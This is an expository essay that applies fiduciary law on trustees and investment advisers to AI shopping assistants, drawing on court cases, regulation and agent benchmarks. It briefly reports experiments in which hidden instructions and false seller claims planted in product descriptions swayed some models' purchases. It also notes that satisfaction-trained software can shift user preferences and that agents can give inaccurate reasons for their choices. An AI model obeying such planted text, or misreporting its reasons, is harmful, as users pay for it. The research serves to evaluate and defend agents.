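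Instead of calculating γ, most firms score each answer, add up the scores and match the total to one of a few ready-made portfolios. Suppose there are six questions worth up to five points each, and 17 points puts a client in a portfolio with 40% in shares, while 18 puts her in one with 60%. For the teacher, one extra point would put another $80,000 in shares. That point might depend on whether she said she would be "concerned" or "very concerned" by a fall in the market.

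Adding up scores also lets one answer offset another. The neighbour without a pension could score so highly on love of risk that this outweighs his inability to afford a loss. A firm can avoid this by scoring tolerance and capacity separately and using the lower result.

### Questionnaires without an adviser

A human adviser can ask a client what she means when she says she wants both "no losses" and "maximum growth", but a robo-advisor may have only her answers to a questionnaire. In guidance issued in February 2017, the SEC staff therefore asked robo-advisors to consider whether their questions are clear to clients and gather enough information to support suitable advice. The staff also suggested that the software alert clients to answers that appear inconsistent, or flag those answers for the firm to follow up. When clients may choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, the staff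 suggested that the firm explain why it thought its recommendation was a better fit.

ESMA says firms should design the form without technical language, layouts that steer people towards one answer, or single questions that cover several subjects. They should generally not let clients skip questions, especially about their finances. To find out whether a client understands risk, a firm should show her examples of the gains and losses she might face and see how she responds. A robo-advisor must also tell her that her answers directly affect the investments, whether it uses other information about her, and how she can reach a human.

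### How well the questions work

In *Assessing suitability* (2011), Britain's Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, reported that nine of the eleven risk-profiling tools it reviewed had weaknesses that could lead to flawed results. The weaknesses included badly chosen answer options and scoring that was too sensitive to small differences.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks stayed fairly stable, and different questions of this kind gave similar results. Their choices in laboratory gambling tasks were much less stable and agreed poorly with one another, which makes it hard to estimate γ reliably from a few hypothetical bets.

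Even a well-measured risk tolerance can change after a shock. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018), in *Time varying risk aversion*, compared survey answers from an Italian bank's clients before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that risk aversion had risen substantially. A firm that sent out new questionnaires during a crash and followed the answers mechanically would sell its clients' shares at low prices. A firm has better reason to rebuild a client's portfolio when she retires than when markets have a bad month.

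The larger problem may be that advisers make little use of the answers. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied Canadian households and found that advisers put clients into similar portfolios whatever their risk preferences or stage of life. The data set covered more than 5,900 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012, according to *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Alpha Architect's summary of the final paper. The researchers knew each client's stated risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

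In the final version, those characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in how much clients held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to about 30%. An adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted his clients' portfolios.

Some of this could come from matching, if cautious people look for cautious advisers. But the adviser still mattered after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between clients, which matching alone can't easily explain. The client's recorded characteristics and the adviser together left most of the variation unexplained, but the study does show that a firm can collect a full profile and then make little use of it. The clients paid about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 points more than for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of assets by retirement date alone.

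An adviser who gives clients the portfolio he holds himself probably believes in it, so a rule against conflicts of interest might not catch him. Similarly, a spending assistant built on a language model might have a mild preference for well-reviewed, mid-priced, Scandinavian-style furniture and buy it for millions of people with different profiles. Providers could check for this by adapting the method Foerster and colleagues used. They would give several assistants the same set of household profiles and measure how much of the difference between baskets comes from the household and how much from the assistant.

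### A profile for spending

Merton's formula can reduce a client's preferences to one number because all the assets pay her in money, and she doesn't mind which company earned it unless she has ethical objections. Purchases matter to people for different reasons, so no single measure of tolerance would tell an assistant how to choose among them. Paying $6 to have the groceries delivered tonight saves the teacher an hour, a cheaper brand of coffee might spoil her breakfast, and a $30 present can be generous to one relative and insulting to another.

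Some requirements cannot be traded against price. A family that keeps kosher won't buy pork even at half price, but an assistant that treats the rule as a strong preference will break it when the discount is large enough. The profile needs to separate prohibitions from preferences that the assistant can weigh against each other.

| What the assistant needs to know | What past purchases reveal | When to ask again |
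|---|---|---|
| Budget and large bills ahead | Usual spending, but not next month's roof repair | After a change in income or housing |
| Who lives there, and their health needs | Very little about allergies or new diagnoses | After a birth, a death or an illness, or before guests stay |
| Taste | A lot for weekly groceries, little for a first sofa | After returns or food left uneaten |
| The value of her time | Something, from the delivery slots she pays for | After she retires or changes jobs |
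| Relationships | Whom she bought presents for, but not why | Before each occasion |
| Principles | What she avoided, but not whether on principle | When she mentions a concern |
| Tolerance for mistakes | Which substitutes she kept or sent back | After a complaint |

European investment firms already ask clients some questions about their principles. They must ask whether a client has "sustainability preferences", which kinds she has, and what minimum proportion of her investments should meet them. ESMA suggests offering standard minimums, such as 20%, 25% or 30%, and tells firms to stay neutral so they don't influence the answer. If a client wants sustainable investments but can't say which kind, the firm may choose for her, provided it explains its choice and records that she didn't specify a kind.

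An assistant could do the same for a user who says she wants to "shop more ethically". It could ask whether she means animal welfare, working conditions or packaging, and suggest what share of her budget to devote to it. It should not combine these concerns into a single "green" setting, because someone who cares about hens may not want to pay extra for recycled cardboard. ESMA similarly warns investment firms about ready-made portfolios that push clients into a combination of criteria they didn't want.

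An assistant may also be buying for more than one person. The teacher gives the instructions and pays, but her husband eats half the food. The assistant has to know whether he can change the list, and whose wishes count when they disagree. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) say a designer should decide who the principals are before working out what is in their interest or doing any technical work.

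### Learning from purchases

Few people want to fill in a form that covers every row of the table. An assistant with access to years of receipts could learn much of this information without asking, and would probably do well with routine purchases such as milk and washing powder. Benthall and Shekman describe inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for learning goals from behaviour. The software observes what a person does and infers the goals that would make those actions the best choices.

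Their main objection is that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the teacher buys the same supermarket cornflakes every week. She may like the taste, want the cheapest box, be buying them for her husband, or just have the habit. All four explanations fit her receipts, but what the assistant should buy when the price doubles or the shop runs out depends on which one is true. A household that never buys peanuts might dislike them, or a grandson might have a life-threatening allergy.

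The method also assumes that people act sensibly in pursuit of their goals. Benthall and Shekman point out that when people don't, software generally cannot infer their goals from their behaviour. They add that a person may want a fiduciary exactly when she is unable to act in her own interest. For example, if someone asks an assistant to help her stop ordering takeaways, the assistant could wrongly infer from her purchase history that she wants to keep ordering them.

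Online grocery orders show that the same shopper can have different preferences at different times. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll have the ice cream soon and the vegetables later*, found that customers who ordered further ahead of delivery spent less and chose a larger proportion of foods such as vegetables. An assistant trained on last-minute orders would therefore learn a preference for ice cream that the customer might not show when ordering for next week. The assistant cannot tell from receipts which order better represents what the customer wants.

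Learning continuously from a user's reactions is also risky because software that gets credit for satisfied users can shift their preferences towards things that are easier to supply, instead of satisfying the preferences they already have. Benthall and Shekman advise against continuous training for that reason and see more promise in having a person teach the system deliberately. In shopping, the teacher could spend the first month editing every basket and giving a reason for each change.

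### How well language models do it

Language models can learn what a client wants from conversation as well as from receipts, and researchers have started to test how much they pick up. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning travel for simulated users who began with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually, often indirectly. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time.

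Remembering and applying what a user has already revealed is a different skill. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao et al., 2025) gave models long histories of conversations with simulated people whose circumstances and tastes changed over time, then tested whether the models could pick the reply that best suited the person's current situation and tastes. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, were right about half the time. A follow-up, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), left most of the preferences implicit, and leading models scored between 37% and 48%. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 53%, so some of the weakness came from how developers had trained the larger models.

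These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The tests also used simulated users with preferences written in advance. Real people may not know whether they would pay $40 more for a quieter dishwasher until they see both, and they partly discover what they care about by choosing. The benchmarks also don't measure whether a person would be happy with a purchase a year later.

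### When the assistant should ask

Asking people what they want can also mislead, because they give inconsistent answers, describe the diet they wish they had, and stop reading after a few questions. Benthall and Shekman recommend combining several kinds of evidence, since each is prone to different errors. For everyday shopping, the assistant could start from past purchases and ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

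As a rough calculation, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the teacher would dislike a new washing powder, and that a bad choice would waste $3. The expected loss is 60 cents, which is less than most people would pay to avoid a message during dinner. If she is just as likely to dislike a mattress that would cost $150 to return, the expected loss is $30 and the assistant should ask. Even a 1% chance of a peanut allergy would justify a question.

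This calculation depends on the assistant knowing roughly how often it is wrong. An overconfident assistant would ask too few questions, and the user would see only the purchases, not the questions it skipped. A provider could check for overconfidence by occasionally asking users about purchases the assistant was sure of and comparing their answers with its predictions.

The assistant should also let the user read and correct what it has inferred, much as an investment client can check her answers to a questionnaire. It might conclude that the teacher avoids dairy when she was only buying oat milk for a visitor, and she could easily fix that in a written profile. Such a profile would reveal more about her than most financial forms do, including illnesses, religion and family quarrels, so the assistant should collect only what the task needs.

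A spending assistant will often have better evidence than a portfolio manager that a profile is out of date. If the teacher's household starts buying half as much food, her husband may have gone into hospital, moved out or died. By the SEC's reasoning, an adviser who learned of such a change would have to consider a new inquiry. An assistant that applied the same standard would ask her whether anything has changed, rather than quietly reduce the order and start suggesting meals for one.

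## The duty of care, and how well delegates perform

An assistant can know exactly what the teacher wants and still make a poor purchase. It might take the first offer it receives, overlook a better one further down the page, or forget that a shop charges for returns. The duty of care covers mistakes like these when a human delegate makes them. Courts and regulators look at how he reached the decision, given what he knew or should have found out at the time, so a good or bad result doesn't by itself show whether he met the duty.

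### From a Boston will to the whole portfolio

The American standard comes from a dispute over the will of John McLean, a Boston merchant. He left $50,000 to two trustees, who were to invest it, pay his widow the income for life, and then divide the capital between Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. When the shares fell, the college and the hospital sued one of the trustees, Francis Amory, to make him cover the loss.

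In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the plaintiffs' argument that company shares were too risky for a trust. It held that a trustee must act faithfully, use sound discretion, and observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term. Justice Samuel Putnam replied to the plaintiffs that other investments could fail too: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." A trustee who had to repay every loss would in effect be insuring the fund without pay.

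Most states preferred a rule that was easier to check. *The Ascent of the Prudent Man*, a paper for the Business History Conference, describes how they followed New York's "legal list" model, in which legislatures and courts set strict criteria for what trustees could buy. The permitted assets were mostly government bonds, mortgages and corporate bonds that met particular tests. From the late 1930s, bankers and lawyers campaigned for the Massachusetts rule, and most states adopted it over the next two decades. The paper criticizes the change because it gave private professionals control over investment decisions that public officials had made.

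A provider could copy the legal list by letting its assistant buy only approved products. That would keep out some bad products, but the assistant could still buy an approved one that doesn't suit the household, or pay twice the going price.

Even under the prudent man rule, courts tended to examine investments one at a time. In a 1974 case about the Bank of New York, New York's highest court said that an overall gain in a portfolio didn't excuse an imprudent investment within it, although the court cleared the bank on the facts. Trustees therefore had reason to avoid any investment that looked risky by itself, even if it would have made the whole fund safer.

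The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, changed this. Under the Act, a court judges each holding as part of the whole portfolio and of a strategy suited to the trust. The Act bans no type of investment outright. The trustee must make a reasonable effort to check relevant facts, use any special skills he has, and diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to. Courts must judge his conduct on the facts at the time, not by hindsight.

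The SEC reasons the same way about advisers. It says a derivative may be in a cautious client's interest if it hedges a risk elsewhere in her portfolio, but may not be if the adviser buys it to bet on prices.

The case for requiring diversification is partly mathematical. Suppose each share a trustee might buy has a volatility of 40% a year and a correlation of 0.25 with every other share. If he divides the money equally among n of them, the volatility of the whole portfolio is:

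40% × √(1/n + 0.25 × (1 − 1/n))

The standard deviation of a portfolio's return might be 40% with one share, about 25% with five and about 21% with 20. In this example it never falls below 20%, because adding shares can't remove the risk that the whole market drops. If all the shares have the same expected return, a trustee who holds just one takes nearly twice the risk of a trustee who holds 20, for no extra expected return.

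In *Estate of Janes* (1997), a bank took over an estate with 71% of its stock portfolio in Eastman Kodak and kept most of the shares while the price fell from about $135 in 1973 to about $40 in 1978. New York's highest court held the bank liable because it had made no formal analysis of the estate, had no investment plan suited to the widow's needs, and had not followed its own procedure for reviewing concentrated holdings. The fall in price was not enough on its own. A bank that had taken those steps and kept some of the Kodak shares for a stated reason would have had a much better defence.

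Household spending has no close equivalent of diversification, since a household gains little from buying many brands of milk. The whole-portfolio test applies more easily. A $25 taxi may look wasteful on its own but be sensible if the assistant saved $90 on the trip by choosing an airport further from town.

### Best execution

A manager who has made a good decision must also carry it out well. An adviser who chooses the brokers for a client's trades has a duty to seek "best execution", which the SEC defines as the most favorable total cost or proceeds under the circumstances. Suppose one broker charges no commission and buys 1,000 shares at $50.03, while another charges $5 and buys them at $50.01. The client pays $50,030 through the first and $50,015 through the second, so the commission-free broker costs her $15 more.

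The SEC expects an adviser choosing a broker to consider reliability, responsiveness and research as well as price, and to evaluate the execution clients are getting "periodically and systematically". Similarly, an adviser need not recommend the cheapest investment, and one who picks the cheapest without considering anything else hasn't met the duty of care.

Shoppers face this problem whenever they might return something. Suppose the assistant is buying the teacher a pair of shoes, and there is a 25% chance she will return them. Offer A costs $100, with free returns. Offer B costs $94, but the shop charges $30 for a return.

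| Offer | Cost if she keeps them (75%) | Cost if she returns them (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $75 |
| B | $94 | $30 | $78 |

Offer A has the higher price but the lower expected cost. If the chance of a return were one in six, the two offers would cost the same on average, and below that B would be the better buy. The assistant should therefore choose A for an unfamiliar brand of shoe but B for a pair identical to the one she has just worn out. A careful buyer would also consider delivery times and whether the shop pays refunds promptly.

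Three times out of four, however, the teacher will keep the shoes and the assistant will seem to have wasted $6, so a reviewer who judged each purchase by its result would mark the better decision as a mistake. Results are better evidence over many purchases. After ten purchases like this, an assistant that always chose B would still be ahead about a quarter of the time, but after 100, only about 2% of the time.

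The duty of care can continue after the purchase. The SEC says an adviser with an ongoing relationship must monitor the client's investments as often as the client's interests require. For some complex short-term products, it says, that means daily. For the shoes, the assistant might only need to remind the teacher of the return deadline a few days before it passes.

### What automated managers have done for investors

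Courts judge individual decisions by their process, but someone choosing a delegate also wants to know how its clients have fared. Three studies of automated investing give some evidence, though the services had different amounts of control over clients' investments.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in 2015. The software examined a client's holdings, proposed a new portfolio, and placed the trades if the client agreed. Because the client had to agree first, this counts as advice rather than discretionary management. The firm's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, so the researchers could compare clients who answered and used it with clients the staff called but couldn't reach.

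The effects depended on how many stocks clients already held. Those who had held fewer than five became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had held more than ten traded more, but their average performance didn't improve. The tool also reduced but didn't eliminate some common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too early while holding on to losing ones.

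In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), Rossi and Utkus studied a service much closer to full discretion, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which combines software with human advisers. The client agrees to a plan, and the service then runs the portfolio. After joining, investors who had previously managed their own money held less cash, fewer individual stocks and more low-cost index funds, and their returns improved relative to the risk they took. The largest gains went to people with little investing experience, a lot of cash, a habit of frequent trading, or money in expensive funds.

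Reher and Sokolinski's *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (2024) also concerns full discretion. It examines who joined Wealthfront, an American robo-advisor, after the firm suddenly cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. Middle-class investors joined, but the poorest did not. A model fitted to the portfolio data implied a moderate welfare gain for the new clients, with middle-aged investors gaining about three times as much as millennials.

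None of the three studies assigned the service at random. This matters most for the Vanguard comparison, since people may hand over their accounts just when they have decided to take investing more seriously. The welfare gain in the Wealthfront study is estimated from a model rather than observed in investors' accounts. Still, the three studies have similar findings. Automated managers seem to help most when people's own portfolios have obvious faults, such as too much cash or too few stocks, and they help by correcting those faults reliably. Many of the same people could probably have got much of the benefit from one cheap, diversified fund.

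### How AI agents choose between products

Shopping has no benchmark like the cheap index fund for judging an assistant, so researchers have built artificial shops where they can control what the agent sees. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes one of the most detailed. The researchers showed AI agents pages of competing products, shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They could then trace differences in the agents' choices to the features they had changed.

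They fitted a standard model that scores each product on its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. A higher score means a higher chance of selection. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. With the label, the agent would choose a product 24.3% of the time if it would otherwise have chosen it 10% of the time. The table gives such a product's chance of selection after three changes.

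| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were more likely to choose products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a sensible shopper would. But a product's position also strongly affected their choices. If a product moved from the second row to the first, its seller could roughly double the price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of about 17%.

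Real shops often list their most relevant products first, so some preference for the top of the page makes sense there. In the experiment, though, position carried no information about quality, and few shoppers would knowingly pay double for a better position. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it, but some position bias remained.

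*Magentic Marketplace* tested a different kind of shopping, in which the agent talks to sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, created simulated customers who wanted particular meals or building work, and simulated businesses with their own agents. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

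utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. A customer who wanted flautas and outdoor seating but got flautas indoors therefore lost the whole price of the meal.

When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The reduction was 44% for GPT-5, though the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning.

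Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later offer. A buyer who accepts the first of three equally good offers loses nothing, so these percentages don't directly measure harm. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that this tendency helps explain why longer lists led to worse outcomes, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

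The two studies partly disagree about the effect of page position. The leading models in *Magentic Marketplace* chose about evenly among three identical businesses in a list, while the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third more than half the time. A list of three may be too short to show the effect, and the businesses differed only in their position.

Sellers' false claims also influenced some agents' purchases. Bansal and colleagues added invented awards, fake customer numbers, warnings about rivals and hidden instructions to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and the smaller open models sent more money to the dishonest businesses. Honest sellers can also gain from better wording. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone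 cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

Newer models have reduced some of these problems but not eliminated them. The revised abstract of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but that strong position biases remain and vary between versions of the same company's models. A later poster on the project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, featuring Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, also reports position effects that differ between models. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran similar shopping tests and found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges shifted agents' choices.

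The most useful recent repeat study is *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models to field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do, and a low ranking put them off less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort, meaning they did less computation before answering.

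*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) measured how well models did realistic consumer tasks written by experts. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.1% in November 2025, up from 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 had the highest score across all four subjects, 56.1%, according to Foody, Nitski and Vidgen's (2025) announcement of the benchmark for the data company Mercor. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are now about a year old.

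Most of these experiments also use invented customers, so no real person can object to a bad result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was more realistic because its Claude agents traded volunteers' own belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then traded in four parallel markets, two of which used only Anthropic's Opus model. Parallel markets let researchers compare how different agents handle the same person's belongings, which someone with only one assistant can't do.

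Letting an agent make the purchase can also avoid a problem with recommendations. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that an assistant may rank the best product first and still lead the user to choose a worse one, because the alternative shown beside it affects how she compares them. Under full delegation, she never sees the two products together. Whether she ends up better off still depends on how sellers change their prices in response.

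### When a bad choice would be a careless one

If the provider owed the same duty of care as an investment adviser, one poor purchase would not breach it. The SEC notes that simple negligence, without any intent to deceive, is enough to violate one of the main provisions it uses against advisers. A reviewer would therefore ask whether a reasonably careful provider would have let its assistant choose in this way.

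Whether an assistant should accept the first offer depends on how much money is at stake and how much harm a delay would do. Suppose sellers' prices for the same fridge are spread evenly between $800 and $1,200. The first offer will average $1,000, while the cheapest of three will average $900. A person might reasonably pay the extra $100 to avoid an afternoon of phone calls, but an assistant can often get two more quotes in a minute or so, so taking the first one would usually be careless. For washing powder priced at $8 to $12, the same comparison saves only $1 on average, and a provider could fairly decide that avoiding a late delivery matters more to the household.

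Contacting 100 sellers wouldn't solve the problem either, because some agents in *Magentic Marketplace* handled long lists badly. A sensible provider might have the language model find a few suitable products, then use ordinary software to add up each one's price, delivery charge and expected cost of returns.

Position bias is harder to excuse, because providers can easily test for it by showing their assistant the same products in a different order and checking whether its choice changes. A provider that has never done this is much like the bank in *Janes*, which didn't follow its own review procedure. Telling the assistant to ignore position wouldn't be enough, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that this barely helped. For larger purchases, the assistant could choose several times, shuffling the list each time, and consult the user if its choices differ.

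Wadi and Ma's results make the provider's settings relevant to the duty of care. More reasoning raises the provider's computing costs, so it has a reason to use less. Low effort is fine for a repeat order of oat milk. But if a provider used low effort to choose a $900 fridge after seeing that it led to worse choices, it would be hard to call a poor purchase an unavoidable limitation of the technology.

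The Prudent Investor Act expects a trustee with special skills to use them, and people will hand over their shopping partly because the provider claims its assistant can compare products better than they can. If the assistant favours products at the top of the page, it is therefore not a full defence that people do too. That defence has some force if the user would otherwise have bought the first thing she saw.

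The duty of care also includes checking sellers' claims. The SEC requires an adviser to investigate an investment enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and it has taken action against advisers who recommended securities without doing so. A restaurant's description of its own awards is weak evidence, and an assistant could check the claim with the body that gives them. It needn't do that for a $12 lunch, but it should check the claims of a wedding caterer or a builder who says he has insurance.

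*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes one way to build this kind of check into the software. The shopping agent's instructions push it to complete the purchase and avoid bothering the user. A separate, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and decides whether the evidence justifies buying. If it doesn't, conventional software stops the agent from paying until the user confirms. The checking model doesn't receive the agent's instructions, so they can't influence its decision. However, false information on the product page may still mislead both models.

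### The record a reviewer would need

A receipt for offer A shows that the teacher paid $100 for shoes. It doesn't show that the assistant knew about offer B, or why it turned down the lower price. To judge whether it took reasonable care, a reviewer would need to see:

- what she asked for, and which facts about her the assistant relied on
- every offer it considered, including the delivery and return terms, in the order it received them
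- its estimate of the chance of a return, and the basis for that estimate
- its reason for rejecting any cheaper offer
- the version of the model and its settings, including reasoning effort

The assistant should save all this when it buys the shoes. If it writes an explanation only after a complaint, it could use facts it didn't have at the time of the purchase. The Prudent Investor Act requires courts to avoid that kind of hindsight.

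Even an explanation given at the time of a purchase may be wrong. An agent that chose a kettle because it was in the top row might give the kettle's rating as its reason, and the rating might be good. The reviewer can test the explanation by running the same model again with the saved offers in a different order. If it chooses a different kettle each time the order changes, the rating wasn't the main reason. A reviewer can't run this test on a human trustee, who can't forget what happened after the decision. But the test works only if the provider keeps the old model available for as long as users can complain, and providers often retire models within a year or two.

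A small, steady bias won't show up in records of single purchases, because a few purchases are too small a sample to separate it from chance. To detect it, the provider would have to review purchases in bulk, as the SEC advises for best execution. It could take 1,000 purchases a month, work out what each cost after returns, and compare that with the other offers the assistant had at the time. If the assistant overpaid by an average of $3 per purchase, each user would barely notice, but a million users who each made 50 purchases a year would lose $150 million between them.

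## The duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest

An assistant that overpays by $3 on each purchase may simply have a fault. But if the shops pay $2 of that to the provider, the provider has a reason not to fix it. The duty of loyalty limits what delegates may gain from decisions they make with someone else's money. Trustees and American investment advisers face different versions of that limit.

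### The trustee's rule

A trustee must not put himself in a position where his own interests could conflict with the beneficiary's, and he must not keep an unauthorised profit from his role. In the English case *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have got the renewal. The Lord Chancellor reasoned that few beneficiaries would get a renewal if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord turned the beneficiary down.

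American trust law is similarly strict with a trustee who buys property from the trust. The beneficiary can generally cancel the sale even if the price was fair. The main exceptions are sales that the trust document allowed, that a court approved, or that the beneficiary agreed to knowing the facts.

Suppose every shop sells the same dishwasher for $600, and one of them pays the assistant's provider $30 for each sale. The teacher loses nothing if the assistant buys from that shop. Under the trustee's rule, the provider would still owe her the $30, because a provider that could keep such payments would soon start to favour the shops that make them.

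### The adviser's rule

An American investment adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm sent an investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it engaged in what traders call "scalping" by buying shares, recommending them to subscribers as long-term investments, and selling its own at a profit soon after the price rose.

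The SEC asked for a court order requiring the firm to disclose the practice. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the SEC did not have to prove either, and that it could require disclosure even if the firm honestly believed its advice was sound.

The Supreme Court drew on an SEC study made before Congress passed the Investment Advisers Act in 1940. In that study, a leading adviser emphasized that a person with a stake in the answer may be biased without noticing it. Under one professional association's code, advisers should earn their money only by charging clients directly. Congress did not go that far. According to the Court, it meant to eliminate conflicts "or at least to expose" them.

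This approach would suit software well because an investigator can establish who paid the provider and whether the user knew about the payment, even though nobody can usefully question a language model about whether it meant to favour a seller.

In European law, the rules on conflicts of interest depend more on whether the manager has discretion. Under MiFID II, a portfolio manager may not keep commissions from third parties, apart from minor non-monetary benefits. An adviser who doesn't claim to be independent may keep some, subject to conditions. A client who approves each recommendation has at least a chance to notice that the recommended products all come from one company, but a client who has handed over the decisions may not check for months.

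### What disclosure has to tell the client

In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC says that an American adviser who discloses a conflict and gets the client's consent does not breach his duty merely by having the conflict, but must still act in the client's best interest. If the teacher's manager tells her that a fund's sponsor pays him, and she consents, he still can't put her savings into that fund if doing so isn't in her best interest.

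The disclosure also has to be specific. An adviser who says he "may" have a conflict when he already has one has not disclosed it adequately. The SEC brought a case against the Robare Group, which had told clients that it might receive certain compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it. By that standard, a shopping provider that collects commission from half the shops it uses could not rely on a line in its terms saying it "may receive compensation from some merchants".

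The SEC accepts that a client may consent to a conflict just by staying with an adviser after he has disclosed it, and it doesn't require the adviser to confirm that she understood. But he can't rely on her consent if he knew or should have known that she didn't understand. The SEC also says that some conflicts may be too complex to explain to ordinary clients, in which case the adviser has to eliminate the conflict or reduce it until he can explain it. A provider whose commissions varied by shop, product and time of day would probably have to simplify its business before it could ask anyone to consent.

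### Schwab's free robo-advisor

Charles Schwab launched a robo-advisor, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015. Unlike most of its rivals, it charged no advisory fee, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) notes. It required clients to hold a set amount of their money in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab paid for the service by moving this cash to its own bank, lending it out, and keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

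The cost to a client is easy to work out:

yearly cost = account × share held in cash × gap between the rate paid and the rate available elsewhere

Suppose a client has $50,000, and her cash earns three percentage points less than it could. The lowest and highest cash shares in the table come from Schwab's filing, as reported in *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (Shidler, 2015).

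| Share in cash | Amount in cash | Yearly cost | Cost as a share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $3,500 | $105 | 0.21% |
| 10% | $5,000 | $150 | 0.30% |
| 30% | $15,000 | $450 | 0.90% |

If Schwab's rate on cash were three points below what other safe investments paid, a client with 10% of her account in cash would lose as much each year as she would to a 0.3% advisory fee, but no charge would appear on her statement. The gap was usually smaller during the period the SEC examined, March 2015 to November 2018, because short-term interest rates were low for most of it. The cost also changes without anyone setting a new price. If the gap widened from one point to five, the same client's annual loss would rise from 0.1% of her account to 0.5%.

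Schwab had partly disclosed the conflict. The filing that Shidler described listed a fee of 0.30%, fully offset by revenue from Schwab's affiliates. The SEC objected to how Schwab explained the amount of cash. In its disclosures, Schwab attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", but its own analysis showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said Schwab had really based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

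Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million repaid profits with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that a judge had dismissed clients' class action over the same product six days earlier.

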